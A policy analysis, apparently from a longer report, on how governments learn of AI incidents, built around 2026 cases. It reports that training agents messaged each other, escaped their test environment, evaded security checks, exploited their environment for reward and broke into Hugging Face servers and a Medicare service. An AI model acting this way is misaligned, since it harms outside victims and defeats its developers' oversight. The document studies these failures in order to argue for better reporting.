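Agents in training had started leaving each other messages two months earlier, on 12 May, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet without the company's permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed at the time. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an internal system to fail, OpenAI opened a security investigation, but the managers in charge did not know that agents were messaging each other. The company repaired the system and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

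AI models were taking a hacking test and looking for the answers. About 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private material. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The other break-in happened earlier but took much longer to discover. On 19 June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Compton (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company discovered the intrusion only when it searched through billions of past runs.

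| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics service |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacted the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Senior officials knew | By 23 July | About 19 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. It is unclear when American officials first heard. A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). OpenAI had already published its announcement by then.

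Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" over the Medicare case (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI emailed the government 29 days after documenting the intrusion, using an address meant for tips from the public. The government then lost more time. Documents tabled in parliament show that staff first looked at the email a day and a half after OpenAI sent it, and that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it after nine days (Information Age 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). A foreign government that sends a notice to the wrong inbox could face the same delay.

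In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported an intrusion that the victim had missed, which is some evidence against the fear that such intrusions will go unreported. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and might not have reported it otherwise. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US government probably could not have warned China until OpenAI found the intrusion, up to 54 days after it happened.

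Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. According to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July three incidents in which one of its models had reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the systems of three organisations.

### What Washington can demand

The United States once had a reporting rule that might have helped. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They had to describe current and planned training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests, whether or not they intended to release the model. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department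 had finalized the proposal.

Since then the federal government has relied mainly on cooperation. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a scheme that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. Both arrangements are voluntary. According to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the White House excluded open models from the scheme and encouraged companies to share the models it does cover close to their release date. Gizmodo reported that officials disagreed about who should review the most powerful models.

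People involved in the scheme told Axios that it has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. One of them described the definition of a covered model as little more than the government telling companies that they would recognise a frontier model when they were making one. Congress has not passed a law that settles what counts as an incident or who should investigate it.

The federal government can still delay the release of a product worth billions of dollars. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models and later lifted the restriction. But the government has no standing right to be told that such a product has escaped from a test.

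Other American officials sought more information about the Hugging Face break-in, but they could do so only because it had already been disclosed. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and members of a Senate subcommittee also sent letters. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena.

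The best independent account has a similar weakness. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), which left out the alerts of May and June. OpenAI described those alerts itself and admitted that an earlier response had been possible. It also disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A government would badly want to know this about a developer, and the American government learned it because the company chose to publish it.

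### State laws with a high threshold

California, New York and Illinois do require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face case may not qualify. The three laws define the term identically. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

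- the model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour;
- it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena considered the first two conditions arguable and the last the hardest to meet, since the break-in caused no injury and little financial loss. The August reports strengthen the case for reporting. METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, which looks more like deception than a search for answers. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But those findings came out five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, and a company that needs an investigation to learn whether it must report can delay reporting until the investigation ends. The Medicare intrusion probably falls outside the definition, because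 an agent that breaks into somebody else's website has not obviously deceived its developer.

Even a compulsory incident report may contain little more than the date and a short summary of what happened. California gives developers 15 days to file one, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. This is the American requirement that comes closest to covering unreleased models, but the federal government may never see the summaries. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what a state can share from such assessments, even though the federal government would have to deal with any threat to national security.

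### What Brussels can demand

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed the Act's threshold, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

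These duties apply only once a model is on the market, as The Next Web notes, and the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident never was. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that a test becomes real-world testing once the agents are inside another company's servers. That would stretch the text, because OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

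The Commission has a firmer basis for acting on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Agents running on that model also took part, and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. But a report on GPT-5.6 Sol alone would omit the model that did most of the damage.

Euronews reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. If it obtains records of their internal tests, European officials could know more about some American models than American officials do. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, so Arnold and Llerena see the Commission as a possible source of this information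 for Washington.

### What Beijing can demand

Chinese law gives the state a good deal of information about AI products and much less about AI research. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes the big chatbots. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks, mostly about content, such as text that undermines socialist values, discriminates or infringes copyright. Officials who read an assessment learn how a model answers questions about Taiwan, but not necessarily whether it can hack into a bank's computer systems.

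The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore use its strongest model in-house for a year without registering it.

Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one hour. If an escaped AI agent damaged a Chinese company's systems, the company would have to report it. It is much less clear that the agent's developer would have to, especially if the victim were an American hospital.

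Beijing can probably find out more than the written rules suggest. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, many large firms have Communist Party committees, and few executives would refuse an official who asked about an unreleased model. None of this helps if the company itself has failed to notice an escape, as happened at OpenAI. Beijing also has fewer people to catch what officials miss. OpenAI faced state prosecutors, members of Congress and a victim willing to talk, while Chinese developers face little such pressure to explain themselves publicly. American officials cannot tell from Chinese law how much the Chinese government knows.

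### Models that nobody outside has seen

American pre-release access, the EU's main duties and Chinese registration all depend on a company offering a model to others. But developers usually use their models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

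Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for AI research, and releases it in July. A government that gets access 30 days before release first sees the model in June, after five months of use. If companies had to report every quarter on all their models, the government would learn of the model within three months, and on average after about six weeks. Under Biden's rule, it should have learned of the model before training ended. The delay for OpenAI's research model is worse than any of these figures suggest, because the company never planned a release that would trigger the government's access.

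Rules that take effect when a model is released also give a company a reason to keep its best model in-house. Duties to report what risk assessments find have a similar flaw, since a company can avoid having anything to report by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for assessments, and want companies to report signs of dangerous ability or failed safeguards before anyone is harmed. A company could send a short notice first and a full account after dealing with the problem.

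Such a duty might also improve what companies know about themselves. OpenAI's team saw an agent on the internet in late May, but the managers who responded to the July failure did not grasp what that meant. If the law had required a report whenever an agent got out of its test environment, somebody would have had to decide in May whether that had happened, and a lawyer or senior manager would probably have heard about it.

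A short notice still leaves officials relying on the company's account of what happened. Days after the Hugging Face disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Auditors could help most with companies' internal models.

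### Whether domestic reporting has to come first

Governments have good reason to collect reports from their own AI developers before promising any to a rival. If Washington had promised Beijing on 1 July that it would report every escaped agent within a day, it would already have been breaking that promise. Agents had reached the internet in May and entered the Medicare service in June, but OpenAI had not understood the first problem or discovered the second. Such a promise would have been irresponsible in Keohane's sense. A government benefits from collecting these reports even if the rival never sees them, so it does not need to wait for an agreement.

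Reporting rules written for domestic purposes may be too slow for a rival, however. Arnold and Llerena think deadlines could be fairly relaxed for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, because lawmakers mainly need to learn from them. But a state that believes it is under attack needs an explanation within hours, so a report that met California's 15-day deadline would come too late for a duty officer in Beijing, even if it satisfied legislators.

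A treaty can also lead a government to impose new duties on its own companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar problem in the 1990s, because private companies make many of the chemicals it covers. It obliges every member to pass the laws needed to carry it out. The United States joined in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law until October 1998 and American companies' declarations were not ready until 2000, so for about three years the United States could not fully meet its obligations. Without the treaty, however, Congress would have been very unlikely to make chemical firms declare their production for international inspectors.

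The US–China incident channel does much less to make developers report to their own governments. The two governments have published no duty to legislate, and an understanding between two presidents does not by itself oblige OpenAI to notify anyone. The channel could still strengthen the case for a law, because officials could tell Congress that the United States had agreed to send notices about incidents it had no reliable way of learning about. Opponents could cite a view in the technology industry, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that controls would only hamper American firms while powerful Chinese models remain free to download. That objection has less force against a duty to report escapes, which is much lighter than a limit on releases, though developers may still fear that their reports would leak.

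The two kinds of duty conflict in one respect, because a company will be less candid with Washington if it expects its report to reach Beijing. The law would therefore have to require a full report to the home government but let that government pass on only a few facts, such as when an intrusion happened and which machines it involved. Otherwise the agreement could leave both governments knowing less than they would without it.

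On balance, the United States should restore compulsory reporting without waiting for China. The requirement should cover internal models and give developers only hours to report an agent that reaches other people's systems. Biden's rule lasted 15 months before his successor revoked it by executive order. Congress could make a new rule harder to remove by putting it into law, and a foreign government that relied on the notices would have reason to object if a later president stopped collecting them.

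## What states leave out of every channel

Even a government that knew everything about its own AI developers would tell a rival only part of it. No existing channel requires the United States or China to report how its military and intelligence agencies use AI, what its secret tests have found, how much computing power the state has, how well developers protect their model weights, or which models its agencies use to break into foreign networks. Outsiders can piece some of this together from laws, presidential orders and procurement notices.

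### Armies and spies

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. He ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced AI models "without delay", and left the most sensitive matters to a classified annex due within 90 days. Even the public part contains admissions useful to Beijing. Trump wanted to close a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, which implies that American officers and analysts were often using weaker models than ordinary customers. He also told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system the armed forces depend on, so he evidently thought one might. Fudan University in Shanghai had published an analysis of the memorandum, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026),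 by 24 June.

Chinese secrecy law is very broad. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), state secrets can concern science and technology as well as defence, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret. Every company and citizen must guard state secrets. According to Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, the 2024 revision added "work secrets", a loosely defined category of information that is not a state secret but needs protection. If a foreign colleague asks a Chinese engineer about a laboratory's tests, the engineer may not know whether it is legal to answer and would be wise to say nothing.

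Yet the People's Liberation Army (PLA) reveals a surprising amount in its procurement notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 of its AI contract notices, which named 1,560 suppliers. Military–civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for military technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents from six months of 2025 requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for Alibaba and iFlytek models. Other notices, which CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* calls "strikingly explicit", requested ways to detect American ships and submarines, or to make and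 spot deepfakes.

A tender shows what an army wants, which may be quite different from what it already has working. China's defence ministry, DeepSeek and the state arms maker Norinco did not reply when Reuters asked about military uses of AI, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story. Much of what the American public knows about Chinese military AI therefore comes from a purchasing website that Beijing could close to foreigners at any time.

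International rules also exclude military AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them (*Article 2 Scope*). If an army and hospitals use the same system, the Act still covers its civilian use. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that exempt uses are hard to separate from covered ones because national security overlaps with ordinary public security.

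UN negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. In the second draft of the scientific panel's mandate, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described an earlier agreement. In the next draft, they limited the scope of the resolution itself. By 17 July, the draft also limited the activities of the panel and the Global Dialogue to that domain, and the General Assembly adopted that wording in August. It is unclear which governments asked for the changes. A separate General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. A general-purpose model used by both a bank and an army therefore falls only partly within each process.

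### Secret tests, computers and hacking

The US government has also started to test AI models in secret. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

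The order did not classify the voluntary scheme for pre-release access, but the White House kept that private too. An official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the scheme just because it was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the scheme covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

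This secrecy makes the published tests less informative. CAISI's reports contain scores for American models, but Chinese officials now know that the NSA may have more accurate ones, so they cannot tell whether a published score is the US government's best estimate.

Britain is more open about what it withholds. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, said in a February policy that it keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It planned to publish only some results, with limits on commercial, sensitive and national security information. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly with companies and within government, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public got aggregate trends. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet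 on that report, adds that findings inform work with national security partners and "international counterparts", so a friendly government may well learn more than a rival can.

Offensive hacking is the hardest subject to document. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that agencies are to assess how advanced models could serve both defensive and offensive operations. The NSA could therefore use the same test result to learn which American systems need repair and which model is best for attacking Chinese ones. Neither the United States nor China publishes which models its hackers use.

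Trump's memorandum asked for a plan, due within 90 days, for high-security AI computing facilities and a national security test range, but did not require the plan to be published. Reuters found that organisations linked to China's PLA wanted and used Huawei's chips, but this gives little idea of how many the PLA itself has.

Trump also gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with companies to protect the companies' models. The work could include vetting staff, guarding data centres and staging practice attacks. A list of the weak points they found would help thieves, but Beijing has a reasonable interest in how well the models are protected, because a criminal who stole one could use it against Chinese hospitals. The White House also told intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. It plans to share the findings with allies, and evidently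 expects spies to learn what other states won't disclose through any channel.

### Reasons for silence

The simplest motive for withholding information is to protect an advantage. Trump's memorandum aims for a "decisive and enduring" lead in AI. Some advantages disappear once the other side knows about them. For example, a secret way into a Chinese network stops working once Chinese engineers fix the flaw.

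A state may equally be hiding a weakness. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a PLA held back by gaps in its data and a lack of combat experience. An army in that position would not want opponents to know which of its AI systems fail. Because states may stay silent about both strengths and weaknesses, a rival learns very little from silence, and a cautious rival will assume strength.

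Governments also withhold information to protect how they got it. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles. This won support at home and abroad, but the director of the CIA later concluded that it had damaged American intelligence collection. If American spies had a source inside a Chinese laboratory, publishing an unreleased model's score could end the source's career or get them killed.

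Governments also withhold information to protect companies' secrets. Executive Order 14409 promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property, without which few would give officials access to an unreleased model. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government is withholding information to protect its companies or to hide a breach. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly subsidising its shipbuilders, South Korea withheld figures on the shipbuilders' costs as commercially sensitive, and the Europeans could not tell which reason applied.

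Finally, a government may want its rival to stay unsure. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and its neighbours have to plan for the possibility. Governments rarely admit to this motive, so there is little evidence of it for AI, but a secret threshold for "covered" models leaves rivals unsure, even if Washington doesn't intend that.

A state may also keep quiet about a rival's violations to protect the rule itself. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising a breach can weaken the rule, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. So if Washington discovered that Beijing had failed to report an AI accident, it might prefer to complain privately.

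### Bodies that can keep a secret

Keohane expected institutions to share information roughly equally among their members. Carnegie and Carson (2020) argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that such sharing makes matters worse when the information is sensitive. A state that could prove a violation often stays silent because others would adapt to what it reveals. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. Publishing only a conclusion does not solve the problem because, as Fearon showed, a state with a stake in the outcome has reason to lie.

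Their remedy is an institution where a state shows the raw evidence to a few officials, who check it and publish only their conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Almost half of international organisations have some procedure for confidential information. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that IAEA members shared more intelligence once the agency could protect it better, and that undeclared nuclear facilities became rarer. It is hard to credit secrecy alone, since the agency also gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s. Still, Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also judged such sharing critical to arms control despite the risks to both sides.

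An institution that keeps states' secrets confidential protects spies' sources and companies' figures well, because its published conclusions can leave them out. It helps much less when the conclusion is itself the secret. A state that wants to hide how weak its models are, or to keep its rival guessing, gains nothing if an inspector keeps the evidence confidential but publishes the finding. States can also choose which secrets to share, and so steer the institution's attention towards their opponents' misconduct.

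No AI body could do this job between Washington and Beijing today. The UN panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to examine military AI. UK AISI comes closest, since it tests unreleased models, guards its methods and publishes selected findings. But it works with British national security agencies, so Beijing would be very unlikely to send it secrets. Washington would be just as reluctant to trust the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded and hosts.

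A new body would also face more capable hackers than most organisations do. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. This was tolerable because the secrets stayed safe from everyone else. But the two states most likely to break into an AI body's systems are the ones it has to keep out. The body should therefore never hold a model's parameters, and should start with secrets that would do limited damage if they leaked.

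The dispute over distillation would suit such a body. American developers could hand over their records of suspicious requests, and accused Chinese companies could submit training records to clear their names. A small office with staff acceptable to both governments could then publish a finding on each case. Outsiders would also learn something if a company refused to take part, though refusal would not prove guilt.

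### Declarations on military AI

Governments have made a few public statements about military AI, which concern policies and intentions more than facts. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though China has not. Endorsing states agree, for example, to test military AI, review its legality and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to release "appropriate" information about how they do this, but each state decides what is appropriate.

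A separate series of summits on military AI has mainly shown how much each government is willing to commit to. China supported a general call to action in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed document from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

Presidents Biden and Xi came closer to a real exchange in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had announced a similar policy in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement. The statement did not require either government to give anything up, and it still allows AI to warn of an attack, choose targets and recommend a response that a leader has minutes to approve. But an official in either country who objected to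 automating a launch could now cite the president's own words.

### Checking computers without seeing models

To verify an agreement on AI, states would have to check facts that they now withhold. Many proposals begin with computing power, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that draw as much electricity as a town. Suppose that a site uses 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site can run about 70,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, reaching the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's reporting rule applied would take

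10²⁶ / (70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

Satellites and electricity records can thus show what a site could do, but not what it did.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole training run. Inspectors could later pick some chips at random and check their records against the log. They would learn how long the training lasted and whether it followed the agreed rules, while the developer kept its parameters and data confidential. The sample can be small. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a hidden run, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one of them.

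| Method | What a rival could learn | What stays hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Size of large sites | What the chips compute | Usable now |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Computing power at those sites | Undeclared sites, and what the chips compute | Usable now, if states admit inspectors |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips' work fits the declared use | Model parameters, if the device is secure | Needs development and testing |
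| Records made by the chips themselves | Whether training followed the rules | Parameters and data, if the design works | Needs new chip features that both sides trust |

The most informative verification methods are the least ready for use. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Monitoring devices would need especially rigorous testing, because each government would suspect the other of hiding a listening device inside them.

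Military sites are the largest gap. Both governments would probably refuse to let inspectors near the computers their spies use, and either could then train a forbidden model on them. An agreement could exempt such sites from inspection but limit their electricity. At 5 megawatts, a site could run about 3,600 of the chips in the example and would need more than two years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit would have to drop as chips became more efficient, and it would not work if a state linked many exempt sites together or hid one.
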